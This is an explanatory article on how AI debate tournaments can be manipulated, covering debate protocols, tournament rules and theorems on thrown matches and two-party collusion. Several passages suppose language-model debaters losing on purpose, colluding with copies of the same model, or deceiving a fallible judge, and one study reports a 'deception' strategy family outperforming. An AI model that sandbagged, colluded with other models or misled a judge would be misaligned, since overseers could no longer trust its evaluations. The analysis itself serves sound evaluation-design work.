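# Strategic Losing and Collusion in AI Debate Tournaments

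## What an AI debate tournament is and where it can be manipulated

In an AI debate tournament, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, argue against one another in pairs. A judge picks the winner of each debate, and a rule combines the verdicts into one overall winner or a ranking. Researchers run these tournaments to learn which model argues best, which style of argument works best, or which of many competing ideas holds up under criticism. As in sports leagues, some rules let a competitor do better overall by losing a contest it could have won, and many more rules let two competitors gain if one loses to the other on purpose. The mathematics of such losses comes from the study of sport and is older than AI debate, but it applies to any contest in which competitors meet in pairs and a rule combines the results.

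### A single debate

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two AI agents argue over a question while a human judges who wins. The hope was that a person who cannot check a difficult answer can still tell which argument holds up against the other side's objections. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then weighs a small factual claim instead of the whole question.

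*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) turned the proposal into a working format for language models. Two models read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The experimenters ask a question about the story and assign the correct answer to one model and a plausible wrong answer to the other. In each of three rounds, both models write arguments of up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing in that round. The judge, a person or another model, cannot read the story. It picks an answer after reading the debate transcript, in which software has marked the quotations that really appear in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a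 debate and 48% without one.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, and model judges tend to favour longer arguments and are affected by the order in which the answers appear. Khan and colleagues therefore made each pair of debaters argue every question twice with the sides swapped, capped the length of the arguments, and ran the model judge on each transcript in both orders. Each result between two debaters covers 582 debates, two for each of 291 questions. Losing to a particular opponent on purpose therefore takes more work than it does in sport, because the debater would have to argue badly in enough of those debates to bring its share of the wins below half.

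### Tournaments in use, and what competes in them

Khan and colleagues wanted to rank debaters by persuasiveness, which they measured by the judge's approval, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. They entered 20 debaters built from four models, all long superseded. Variants of the same model differed in how much drafting went into each argument. In one setting, the model wrote up to 32 candidate arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive.

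Khan and colleagues used a *Swiss format*, which has a fixed number of rounds, pairs debaters with similar records, and eliminates nobody. They began with a list of 20 debaters ordered by expected strength. In each round, every debater met the nearest neighbour on the list that it had not yet faced, and the winner took a point. The organisers then sorted the list again by points. With an odd number of debaters, one would have sat out each round with a *bye*. They computed Elo ratings, strength scores of the kind used in chess, from the win rates. The number of rounds is usually the base-2 logarithm of the number of debaters, rounded up, which is five for 20 debaters. Khan and colleagues stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would not have been worth running. The four rounds took 40 pairings and about 23,000 debates. A *round robin*, in which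 every debater meets every other, would have taken 190 pairings and about 110,000 debates.

Later work has used newer models for the same purpose. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) ranks them by win rate, averaged over both sides of each question, and separately by Elo. OpenAI's o3 ranked first, winning 76% of its debates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A second use of the tournament is to compare debating strategies instead of models. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven et al., 2025) describes a system called DebateQD, in which each strategy is a short instruction such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You invent data". The same Qwen 2.5 model follows all of the instructions. DebateQD starts with 35 of them in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception, and pairs them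 in a Swiss tournament. Each pair has four debates, so that each strategy defends both the right and the wrong answer and speaks both first and second. A judge model scores the debates, and the strategy with the higher total gets the point. After each generation, DebateQD removes the worse half of every family, and a language model writes new variants of the survivors. The process runs for 20 generations.

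Reedi and colleagues reversed the selection in one family, a control group called "Inept Persuasion". They removed its best performers each time, so an instruction in that group survives by losing. The reversal was deliberate, and the instructions are only text. But the debates in this family follow the same protocol as all the others, so the case still shows that the value of a win depends on what the organisers do with it afterwards.

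Debate is also used to test models. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice test, and deleted the wrong options. One model defends the official answer, and its opponent has to invent and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, does not know which answer is official and can ask for more rounds, up to a total of five. If it has not picked a winner by then, the defender of the official answer wins by default. A memorised answer helps little in this format because the model has to defend it against an opponent's attacks. When Cao and Zhao trained a small Llama model on the test questions, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debate.

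Their format is a double round robin. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and each pair debates 50 questions in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates. Models are ranked by total wins. DeepSeek V3 won 759 of its 1,000 debates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 718. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2025) also matched each of its nine models against every other, on 25 open-ended topics such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. It credited a model with a topic only if the model won from both sides. Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) introduced a public arena, run by the Chinese institute BAAI, where models debate in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean.

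Google's Co-Scientist, a system built on the company's Gemini models, proposes research ideas and ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026), describes how it works. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. A component called the Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated scientific debate of several turns for the highest-rated ones and a quicker, single-turn comparison for the rest. Similar hypotheses are more likely to be paired, and new or highly rated ones get matches first. Another component writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, and the originals stay in the tournament and compete with them.

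The competitors in Co-Scientist are hypotheses, which have no stake in the result and cannot hold back an argument. One system argues both sides. Scientists can enter their own ideas and may care how they do, but they do not argue for them in the matches. Ratings can still be wrong because of a bad comparison or an unlucky series of pairings. Strategic losing requires a debater that both influences the result and stands to gain from it. The model tournaments come closest to meeting that condition.

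### The tournament as a graph

To reason about manipulation in general, mathematicians reduce a tournament to who beat whom. In the standard definition, given by Ding, Li and Wang (2026) in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, each competitor is a point, and an arrow between every two points runs from the winner to the loser, so n competitors give n(n − 1)/2 arrows. An arrow may represent one debate or, as with Khan and colleagues, the overall result of several hundred.

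Take four debaters, A, B, C and D, and suppose that their six debates would go as follows if everyone tried to win:

- A beats C and D.
- B beats A and C.
- C beats D.
- D beats B.

A *tournament rule* is a function that takes all six results and returns either a winner or each debater's probability of winning the tournament. A rule that returns probabilities is *randomised*. The simplest rule is the *Copeland rule*, which chooses a debater with the most wins. Here A and B have two wins each and C and D have one, so the rule needs a tie-break. If it uses a coin toss, A and B each win the tournament with probability 1/2.

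A debater that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*. The example has none, since every debater has lost at least once. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. This is a modest requirement, since it would be hard to justify ranking anyone above an undefeated debater, and the Copeland rule satisfies it.

*Single elimination* is a bracket in which one loss removes a debater. Much depends on the draw, and theorists usually make the draw random. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) spells out the procedure: place the n competitors at random in a bracket whose size is the next power of two, and fill the empty places with byes. Six debaters would go into a bracket of eight with two byes. Four debaters fit exactly, and there are three equally likely draws:

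| First round | Winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | B and C | B beats C |
| A–C and B–D | A and D | A beats D |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | B beats A |

So B wins the random bracket with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, whereas the same six results gave them equal chances under the Copeland rule.

The theory assumes that every pair of debaters has a fixed result, whether or not they ever meet. This lets a bracket count as a function of all the results, even though a bracket of four holds only three of the six possible debates and its outcome depends only on those three. A Swiss tournament is also such a function once the starting order is fixed. With four debaters and two rounds, it produces the same winner as the bracket, because the two first-round winners meet in the second round. Unlike in the bracket, the first-round losers also debate again, so every debater gets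 a place.

A round robin has a fixed schedule, so a result changes only the score, but in a bracket or a Swiss tournament a result also helps determine whom a debater meets next. With the first draw in the table, for example, B wins the title without facing D, the one debater that would have beaten it.

A Condorcet winner, a debater that beats all the others, prevents much manipulation if the rule is Condorcet-consistent. Debaters that conspire without the Condorcet winner can change only the results among themselves, so it stays undefeated and still wins. If the Condorcet winner is one of the conspirators, they already have the title. Conspirators can therefore gain the title only when every debater has lost to somebody, which means that the results contain a cycle, as they do here, where A beats D, D beats B and B beats A.

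Such cycles seem to be rare among current debaters. Cao and Zhao found only one violation of a strict ranking among their 55 pairs, and it was marginal. But each pair met a hundred times, and the results would probably be less orderly with fewer debates or with debaters of nearly equal strength. Having an undefeated debater also protects only the top place, not the order of the debaters below it.

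### Four kinds of manipulation

A debater may gain by *throwing a debate*, that is, by losing on purpose one that it could have won. At the 2012 Olympics, four women's badminton pairs that had already qualified for the knockout rounds tried to lose to avoid stronger opponents in the quarter-finals, and officials disqualified all four. Ding and colleagues cite this as an example of a format that discourages trying to win. A debate tournament that used early rounds to set a later bracket could create the same incentive. Rules are called *monotone* if no debater can ever raise its chance of winning the tournament by throwing a debate.

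Far more rules allow a debater to lose for an ally's gain. If D throws its debate to B in the four-debater example, B has beaten everyone and wins for certain. B's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1 under the Copeland rule and from 2/3 to 1 under the random bracket. D had no chance under either rule, so it gives up nothing. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) states that there is room for manipulation whenever the receiver's chance of winning goes up by more than the thrower's goes down, whatever the thrower's motive. A well-known example from football is the "Disgrace of Gijón" at the 1982 World Cup, where West Germany's narrow win over Austria sent both teams through at Algeria's expense.

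Some debate tournaments include many versions of the same model, which are obvious candidates for an alliance. Of the 20 debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament, seven were GPT-4-Turbo with different drafting settings and seven were variants of Claude 2.1. In DebateQD, a single model generates every competitor's arguments. An organiser who enters many copies of a model can hardly assume that they will act independently, although a shared origin does not by itself imply a shared interest or a plan to collude.

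A debater can also throw a debate to change how others rank. D's loss to B moves A from a tie for first place to second, so D, or whoever controls it, might throw the debate because it benefits from A's fall, even if it doesn't care about B. This matters when rankings are published, because a place near the top has value even without a prize. In Cao and Zhao's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 41 wins behind DeepSeek V3, and each pair of models met in 100 debates. A single opponent that would have won 42 of its debates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have put that model first by throwing all 42, with every other result unchanged.

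Misleading the judge differs from throwing a match because the debater is trying to win. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge rewards the model that seems more factual over the one that is. In an example run that Reedi and colleagues report, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two of 20 generations, which suggests that the judge accepted a fair amount of fabrication. The remedies are better judges and better debate protocols. Organisers can cheat too, and Ding and colleagues point to a separate literature on how an organiser might choose a single-elimination bracket to favour a particular competitor. The theory of thrown matches covers neither problem. It takes the draw and the verdicts as given, and counts a debate won by deceiving the judge as an ordinary win.

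## Losing a debate to improve one's own result

A debater without an ally can sometimes gain by deliberately losing a debate, depending mostly on the tournament format. Losing on purpose can never help it win the title in a plain round robin or a plain bracket. It sometimes can when early results decide who meets whom later, as they do in many tournaments in both sport and AI debate.

### Rules under which losing never helps

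Write r_i(T) for the probability that a rule r makes debater i the winner when the results are T. Take any debate that i wins in T, against some debater j, and let T′ be the same results with that one debate reversed. The rule is monotone if

r_i(T) ≥ r_i(T′)

for every such i, j and T. Both *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* and Ding and colleagues use this definition. It compares a debater's chances with and without one win and holds every other result fixed.

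The Copeland rule, which chooses a debater with the most wins, is monotone. If i throws a debate to j, i has one win fewer and j has one more. After the throw, i can win the tournament only if nobody else has more wins. But in that case, i would have been the sole leader without the throw and certain to win. So the throw can't help i, however the rule breaks ties. In the earlier four-debater example, where A and B tie for first place, a throw from A to C would leave B and C in the lead and cut A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 0.

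A fixed single-elimination bracket is monotone because changing i's win over j to a loss either has no effect, if the two never meet, or eliminates i immediately. A random bracket is an average over fixed brackets, so it is monotone too.

The assumption that other results stay fixed can fail when players have a reason to conserve effort. Krumer, Megidish and Sela studied a round robin with four equal players and two identical prizes, in which effort reduced a player's payoff whether they won or lost. Depending on the first round, a player may do best by losing in the second, because later opponents adjust their effort to the standings, which can change the remaining results. An AI debate tournament could have the same problem if each debater had a single computation budget for the whole event. Khan and colleagues fixed how much drafting each debater did per argument, so debaters could not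 save computation for later debates.

### How a second stage changes the incentive

A debater may benefit from losing a debate if the loss doesn't eliminate it and changes which opponent it faces next. The most common format that allows this is a group stage followed by a bracket.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B. Each holds a round robin and sends its first two debaters to the semifinals, where each group's winner meets the other group's runner-up. If everyone tries to win, the debates go as follows:

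- In group A, X beats everyone, and W beats everyone but X.
- In group B, Z finishes first and Y second.
- Between the groups, Y beats X, W beats Y, and X beats Z.

X is the best debater in its group, but winning the group sends it straight to the one qualifier that can beat it.

| | X tries to win every debate | X throws its group debate to W |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | X first, W second | W first, X second |
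| Semifinals | Y beats X; W meets Z | W beats Y; X beats Z |
| Final | X is already out | X beats W |

By losing to W on purpose, X makes W the group winner, so W meets Y in X's place and eliminates Y. X then beats W to win the title. X needs no agreement with W, which tries to win every debate.

X and W meet twice here, with different results, but the definition above allows only one result per pair, so it doesn't quite fit. *The “no justice in the universe” phenomenon* (Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin, 2018) gives a version that covers such formats. It treats a tournament as a procedure that picks each match based on the results so far, possibly with some coin tosses, and calls the tournament *honest* if a player can never be better off losing the current match.

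The example depends on a cycle in which X beats W, W beats Y, and Y beats X. If X could also beat Y, it would have no reason to avoid Y.

When results are uncertain, a player can gain by losing a group match even if the group stage has otherwise ranked everyone correctly, unlike in the earlier example, where Y placed below Z although Y was the greater danger to X. Hegarty and colleagues cite an example by the mathematician Allen Schwenk, in which eight players have a clear order of strength. A stronger player has at least an even chance of beating any weaker one, and does at least as well as the weaker one against any other player. Yet in a bracket with standard seeding, where the top seed starts against the bottom seed, the second-best player is more likely to win the tournament than the best. If a group stage decides the seeding, the best player may therefore gain by losing a group match,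 even when the better player has won every other match so far.

### The 2012 Olympic badminton case

The women's doubles in London had 16 pairs in four groups of four, and the top two in each group advanced to a bracket. In group D, one of the favourites lost a match and finished second, which put it in the half of the bracket that the winner of group A would enter. The runner-up of group A would go into the other half.

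The last match in group A was between two pairs that had already qualified, so it decided only which of them would finish first. Both tried to lose, repeatedly serving into the net, and no rally lasted more than four shots. The loser would go into the opposite half of the draw from a strong pair that had finished second in another group. It could then meet that pair only in the final, when it would already be sure of at least a silver medal, and someone else might have beaten the strong pair before then.

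The match then created the same problem in group C. Its loser, also a strong pair, finished as runner-up and was due to play the winner of group C, so both pairs in that group's last match tried to lose as well. Officials disqualified all four pairs, partly for "not using one's best efforts to win a match", a charge quoted by Csató (2022) in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*.

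The players were easy to catch because both sides were trying to lose. Deliberate losing is much harder to prove when only one side does it. At the 2006 Winter Olympics, Sweden's ice hockey team lost its last group match 3–0 to Slovakia and finished third, when a win would have guaranteed at least second place. As a result, it played Switzerland in the quarter-final instead of Canada. Sweden beat Switzerland 6–2 and later won the gold medal. In a 2011 interview Peter Forsberg, one of the team's stars, seemed to admit that it had thrown the match, though Hegarty and colleagues note that people still dispute what he meant. It would be at least as hard to tell whether a strong model in an AI debate had made a weak argument on purpose.

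### Pauly's theorem and the redesigns it rules out

An obvious response is to keep the groups and repair the bracket. Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proved that this cannot fully work. The theorem concerns tournaments whose first stage consists of round-robin groups and whose first- and second-placed competitors both advance. As usually restated, it holds that no second stage can make the whole tournament satisfy all of these conditions:

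- It is symmetric, so that being in one group is no better than being in another.
- It is Condorcet-consistent, so that a competitor that beats everyone wins.
- It is monotone, so that nobody can gain by losing.

The University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014) explains that Pauly, a researcher there, did part of the proof by computer. He turned tournament designs and the conditions on them into formulas, then used the computer to check which designs met which conditions.

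The condition on undefeated competitors rules out a lottery among the four qualifiers. A lottery would be symmetric, and nobody could gain by losing, but a debater that had beaten everyone would win only a quarter of the time.

The theorem applies to more than seeding. If the organisers ignore group places and draw the four qualifiers into a bracket at random, X can no longer choose its half of the bracket, but it can still influence who qualifies with it. In a modified version of the earlier example, W loses to Y, Z beats Y, and group A has a fifth member, V, that loses to X but would beat Y. X wins all four of its group debates. W and V win two each, and W takes second place because it beat V.

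With W in the bracket, X wins the title in only one of the three draws, the one in which Z meets Y first and eliminates it. With V in the bracket, X also wins the draw in which V meets Y. So X deliberately loses its group debate to V. V now has three wins and overtakes W, while X still qualifies with three. X's chance of the title rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

Random draws between group winners and runners-up, which Olympic badminton adopted for 2016, can also reward a team for finishing second after an upset. Csató argues that every team has an interest in winning its group under such a draw, because group winners are on average stronger than runners-up. That is reasonable before the groups begin, but an upset can leave a dangerous team as a runner-up. With four groups and one such runner-up, the winner of another group has a one-in-three chance of meeting it in the next round. A team that finishes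 second avoids that match because it will face a group winner instead.

Changing the timetable doesn't rule out strategic losing either. After the 1982 World Cup, football's governing body FIFA began scheduling the last matches in each group at the same time. The University of Groningen notes that Pauly's result applies to this arrangement too. Simultaneous matches give teams less information, but they don't change what a team gains by finishing second.

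The theorem shows that a reason to lose can arise, but not how often. Csató estimated this for the 2022 World Cup by simulation. The bracket paired the groups so that each group's winner met the runner-up of its partner group, and one group in each pair finished its matches before the other. Csató counted a case whenever the runner-up of the finished group was stronger than its winner and the leader of the other group could drop to second by conceding no more than five extra goals in its last match. The probability was about 25%. Changes to the match schedule and the group pairings lowered it by at most 3 percentage points. The figure depends on the spread of strength among those football teams, so it doesn't carry over to language models, but it does show that the incentive is not just a mathematical rarity.

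Tournaments can prevent this manipulation by letting only the group winners advance. Vong (2017) proved that this rule is both necessary and sufficient for tournaments with any number of group stages. A debater must then finish first to continue, so it can't get an easier route by losing. The drawback is that two excellent debaters in the same group can't both advance, and Csató observes that nearly all real tournaments let at least two through.

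A compromise that also admits the best remaining teams has its own problems. *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup* (2026) argues that a ranking of third-placed teams from different groups cannot simultaneously rely only on results within each group, reward better performance, and leave no team with a reason to underperform. Reusing group results in the next stage would save debates in an AI tournament, where a single pairing can take hundreds, but it is also risky because it gives a team a reason to care which of its rivals advances with it. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) shows that the 2014 European men's handball championship, which reused results this way, was open to manipulation.

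### Early losses in the Swiss format

Each round of a Swiss tournament can create the same incentive as a group stage, although the tournament has no separate stages. Chess players call an attempt to exploit this a *Swiss gambit*. A player deliberately draws or loses an early game to meet weaker opponents afterwards, and hopes to finish higher than they would have by winning.

Throwing a debate gives up a point, so it improves a debater's result only if the debater then scores over a point more against easier opponents than it would have against harder ones. In a three-round tournament with eight debaters, a debater might win its opening debate, lose to another winner, and then lose to a strong debater with the same record, finishing with one win. If it throws the opening debate instead, it meets another first-round loser and wins. It may then meet a weaker debater that also has one win and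 beat it, finishing with two wins.

Throwing a match can improve a debater's place but can't win it the title. The four first-round winners meet one another, and then the two still undefeated meet, so exactly one debater finishes with three wins. A thrown match also rules out the title in any Swiss tournament without draws, as long as undefeated debaters meet each other whenever possible and there are few enough rounds. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters played four rounds, which always leaves at least one undefeated, so a debater that had thrown a match could not have led on points. That would not have been guaranteed with the usual fifth round, because the only undefeated debater left could have lost.

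For the lower places, Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023) provide data from simulated chess tournaments in *The Swiss Gambit*. They ran 1,000 tournaments of 32 players and five rounds, using the official pairing rules of the International Chess Federation and Elo ratings drawn evenly from 1000 to 2600. One player at a time could try a gambit, once, while everyone else played to win. That player could decide after every other game in the round had finished, which favours the gambit.

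In one version of the simulation, the ratings determined every result in advance. The gambit player could therefore work out how the rest of the tournament would go after a win, a draw or a loss, and choose the result that led to the best final place. An average tournament offered 12 opportunities for a profitable gambit across all players, worth 28 places in total, or a little over two each. With 11 rounds, the average rose to 54, worth about three places each. A wider range of playing strength also favoured gambits, partly because fewer draws left players with more wins to give away.

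The other version drew each result at random, with probabilities fitted to almost 4 million real games. To judge a gambit, the player simulated the rest of the tournament 200 times for each possible result and gave up points only if the final places were significantly better. Hardly any opportunities remained, and those the player took brought no gain on average. With looser tests, such as comparing the average or median final place, the player lost places. Cseh and colleagues conclude that a successful gambit requires very accurate predictions, and that even then it has little effect on the overall ranking.

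AI debate tournaments could be more exposed to strategic losing than chess tournaments. A chess pairing is one game, whereas each pairing in Khan and colleagues' tournament combined 582 debates, and the overall winner of so many is easier to predict than the winner of one. This makes the tournament more like the version of the simulation with fixed results. But the debater would have to know the standings and roughly how strong the others were, and nothing in the format itself gives a model that information. Elo ratings also weaken the incentive, since a win over a weak opponent adds less to a rating than a win over a strong one.

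A gain of two places matters most when the ranking has a cutoff. DebateQD removes the worse half of each family of instructions, so two places can decide whether an instruction survives. However, each pairing consists of only four debates, which makes its result harder to predict, and an instruction cannot plan a loss. The risk would be greater if the same format were used to select among models that knew the rules and the standings.

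In university debating tournaments, teams with similar records meet in the early rounds, and those above a cutoff go on to elimination rounds. Du Toit modelled this format in *An Evaluation of Four-Team-Per-Contest Swiss (Power Paired) Tournament Structures Using Computer Models*, with data from the 2014 world championships. An AI tournament built the same way would give debaters two reasons to lose early: easier opponents in the next round and a better position in the bracket.

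Cseh and colleagues leave open whether any change to the Swiss format would remove the incentive to lose altogether. A full round robin gives debaters no incentive to lose in order to win the title, but it takes many more debates.

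## Two debaters who fix the debate between them

Even under a monotone rule, throwing a debate can raise the opponent's chance of winning the tournament by more than it lowers the thrower's. Two debaters who have the same developer, or who can share a prize, may therefore have reason to fix the debate between them. Any rule that always crowns an undefeated debater allows some pairs to increase their combined probability of winning this way. The lowest possible limit on a pair's gain under such a rule is 1/3, and some rules achieve it.

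### Measuring a pair's gain

Take two debaters, i and j, and let T and T′ be two sets of results that differ only in the debate between them. A rule r is *2-SNM*, short for strongly non-manipulable by coalitions of two, if

r_i(T) + r_j(T) = r_i(T′) + r_j(T′)

for every pair and all such results. In words, the probability that one of the two takes the title doesn't depend on which of them wins their debate. The condition is an equation because either set of results could be the honest one. If the sum were larger on one side, a pair whose honest result lay on the other side would have a reason to reverse it.

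Altman and Kleinberg (2010), in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections*, introduced this definition for randomised rules. It is based only on the pair's combined chance of winning, so it suits two debaters that don't mind which of them wins. They also studied a weaker condition, under which a fix counts as a manipulation only if it leaves neither partner worse off and at least one better off. Several Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy this weaker condition. A rule can therefore guarantee that an undefeated debater wins and still stop all pairs in which each partner protects its own chances, but partners that will sacrifice their own chances for each other are harder to stop.

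Since exact 2-SNM turns out to be too much to ask, theorists measure how far a rule falls short of it. A rule is *2-SNM-α* if, for every pair and every way of fixing their debate,

r_i(T′) + r_j(T′) − r_i(T) − r_j(T) ≤ α.

At α = 0 no pair can gain anything, and at α = 1 the rule offers no protection. The value of α limits the increase in a pair's joint chance of winning, so with α = 1/3, a pair that starts at 1/2 can reach at most 5/6.

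α limits what a fix is worth, and so how large a penalty is needed to deter it. If the organisers catch one fix in ten, the penalty would have to exceed three and a third times the value of the title when α is 1/3, and about ten times when α is close to 1. Jon Schneider, Ariel Schvartzman and Matthew Weinberg, who proposed the measure in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, concluded that even the best rule may need penalties on the scale of the prize.

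### Why some pair can always gain

Suppose there are three debaters, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Nobody is undefeated, but any two of them can change that by reversing one result:

- If A throws its debate to B, B has beaten everyone.
- If B throws its debate to C, C has beaten everyone.
- If C throws its debate to A, A has beaten everyone.

A Condorcet-consistent rule must then give the undefeated debater the title with certainty.

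A rule that uses no randomness has to pick one of the three, say A. B can then throw its debate to C, which makes C the winner instead of A and raises the pair's chance of winning from zero to certainty. Whichever debater the rule picks, the other two can do the same. *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009) uses this argument to prove that no deterministic rule for three or more debaters can be both Condorcet-consistent and immune to manipulation by pairs.

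Randomness helps, but only up to a point. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the three debaters' chances under the honest results. Each pair can raise its joint chance to 1, so a rule that is 2-SNM-α must satisfy

p_A + p_B ≥ 1 − α, p_B + p_C ≥ 1 − α, p_C + p_A ≥ 1 − α.

Adding the three lines counts each debater's chance twice, and the three chances add up to at most 1. So 2 ≥ 3(1 − α), which gives α ≥ 1/3. The fairest rule gives each debater a chance of 1/3, and every pair can then raise its joint chance from 2/3 to 1. A rule that favours one debater lets some pair gain more. With chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, the two debaters with 1/4 could raise their joint chance from 1/2 to 1. The argument also covers larger tournaments, because adding debaters that lose to A, B and C doesn't change it.

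Altman and Kleinberg had already shown that no randomised Condorcet-consistent rule is exactly 2-SNM. Schneider and colleagues gave the figure of 1/3 in 2016. They also noted that three-way cycles occur in practice among the best professional tennis players.

At most three pairs in any tournament, however large, can create an undefeated debater by fixing the debate between them. One partner must have lost exactly once, and the other must be the debater that beat it. If k debaters have one loss each, they meet one another in k(k − 1)/2 debates, and each of those debates gives one of them a loss. Those losses can't total more than k, so k is at most three. Ding and colleagues build their own rule around these debaters with a single loss. Other fixes can also benefit a pair, but only because of how a particular rule treats results in which nobody is undefeated.

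### What it costs to drop the guarantee

The proof leans entirely on Condorcet consistency, so it is natural to ask what happens without it. Altman and colleagues replaced it with a far weaker demand, that every debater should win the title under at least some set of results. With exactly three debaters, no deterministic rule can meet even this demand and also resist every pair. With any other number, one can. For four debaters, their rule looks at only two debates:

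| | A beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A wins the title | C wins the title |
| B beats A | B wins the title | D wins the title |

If A and B reverse the result of their debate, the title moves between A and B or between C and D, so it never moves from an outsider to the pair. The same is true of A and C, and no other debate affects the title. Under this rule, therefore, no pair can take the title from an outsider by fixing the debate between them. But it is a poor rule for a contest, because D's own debates have no effect, and D can beat all three opponents and still lose the title.

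Altman and Kleinberg found something more sensible by allowing randomness: choose two debaters at random and give the title to whichever of them won their debate. A debater's chance is then

2/(n(n − 1)) × (number of debates it won),

where n is the number of debaters. Two partners play one debate against each other, and one of them wins it. Reversing the result moves a win from one to the other and leaves their total unchanged, so their joint chance can't change either. The same holds for any coalition, since each internal debate gives its members exactly one win between them.

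In the earlier example, A beats C and D, B beats A and C, C beats D, and D beats B. The random-debate rule gives A and B a chance of 1/3 each and C and D a chance of 1/6 each. If D throws its debate to B, B's chance rises to 1/2 and D's falls to 0. Their combined chance stays at 1/2.

The serious drawback is that an undefeated debater can easily miss the title. It has n − 1 wins, so its chance of the title is 2/n, only twice that of an average debater. That chance is 1/2 with four debaters and 1/10 with 20.

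A rule that is exactly immune to trios as well as pairs cannot improve on 2/n. Suppose the debaters are strictly ranked, so that each beats everyone below it. If the strongest of three neighbours in the ranking throws its debate to the weakest, the three form a cycle and become interchangeable, so a rule that ignores names gives them equal chances. But exact immunity means this fix can change neither the joint chance of the two who made it nor the joint chance of all three. The middle debater's chance must therefore have equalled the average of its neighbours' chances before the fix. The same is true of every three neighbours, so chances fall in equal steps from top to bottom. If they also add up to no more than 1, the top debater's chance is at most 2/n.

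An undefeated debater can have a better chance of winning if the rules need only be immune to pairs. That chance still can't exceed 2/3, again because of the three-way cycle. Altman and Kleinberg searched for the best rules by computer and came close to this limit. With six debaters, the best chance was about 0.65 for rules that may name no winner and about 0.62 for rules that must always name one. With four debaters, one rule reaches exactly 2/3, but it names no winner a third of the time when somebody is undefeated.

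Organisers of an AI debate tournament may have more reason than a sports league to relax Condorcet consistency. Schneider and colleagues call it non-negotiable in sport, where everyone can see who won each match. They think a weaker requirement suits elections better, because the pairwise comparisons there are only implicit. AI debates have explicit results, but a fallible judge produces them. The judge's mistakes may leave a weaker debater undefeated or give the strongest one a loss it didn't deserve.

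Suppose that the strongest of 20 debaters deserves to win all 19 of its pairings, but each has an independent 5% chance of being judged wrongly. It will then finish undefeated only about 38% of the time, so a guarantee for undefeated debaters is less useful than it would be with perfect judging. But this is a weak argument for the random-debate rule, which relies on one result and would give the strongest debater the title only 9.5% of the time. If the aim is to find the best debater, an unreliable judge is a reason to use more verdicts. Choosing the debater with the most wins takes all 19 of the strongest debater's results into account, and would give it the title at least 38% of the time.

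The random-debate rule makes more sense where nobody needs a single champion. Altman and Kleinberg point out that the chances can also be read as shares of a prize. Each win then earns an equal share, which would be 1/28 of the prize for eight debaters playing 28 debates. If organisers divided computing time this way, a coalition couldn't increase its total by fixing debates between its members, and an undefeated debater would still get the largest share.

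### Why a random bracket holds the gain to 1/3

For those who do want a champion, Schneider and colleagues proved that a random single-elimination bracket is 2-SNM-1/3, the best possible for a Condorcet-consistent rule. The four-debater example, where D's throw raises B's chance from 2/3 to 1, already shows the worst that can happen:

| First round | If D beats B | If D throws to B |
|---|---|---|
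| B–D and A–C | D goes through and loses to A | B goes through and beats A |
| A–D and B–C | B wins the title | No change, because A eliminates D first |
| A–B and C–D | B wins the title | No change, because C eliminates D first |

Fixing the debate helps the two debaters in one out of three brackets. This proportion is the maximum in every tournament. The proof matches each bracket in which a fix helps with two others in which it doesn't.

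Let j be the thrower, which would beat i in an honest debate. The fix can pay only if the two meet in the bracket and if j, after beating i, would lose to somebody later. If they never meet, their debate changes nothing. If j would go on to win the title, the pair has it already. So take a bracket in which they meet and j would later lose. Among all the opponents j would face on the way to the title, let k be the last that can beat it. From this bracket one can construct two others:

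1. Exchange the part of the bracket that i had to win before meeting j with the part of the same size that contains k. Now j meets k in the round in which it would have met i. It loses, so i and j never meet and the fix is useless.
2. Exchange j's part of the bracket with k's instead. Now i meets k at the point where it would have met j. If i and j still meet later, j beats i and then everyone after that, because k was the last opponent that could stop it. The pair gets the title without a fix.

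In the example, i is B, j is D and k is A. Exchanging B with A turns the first draw in the table into the second, and exchanging D with A turns it into the third.

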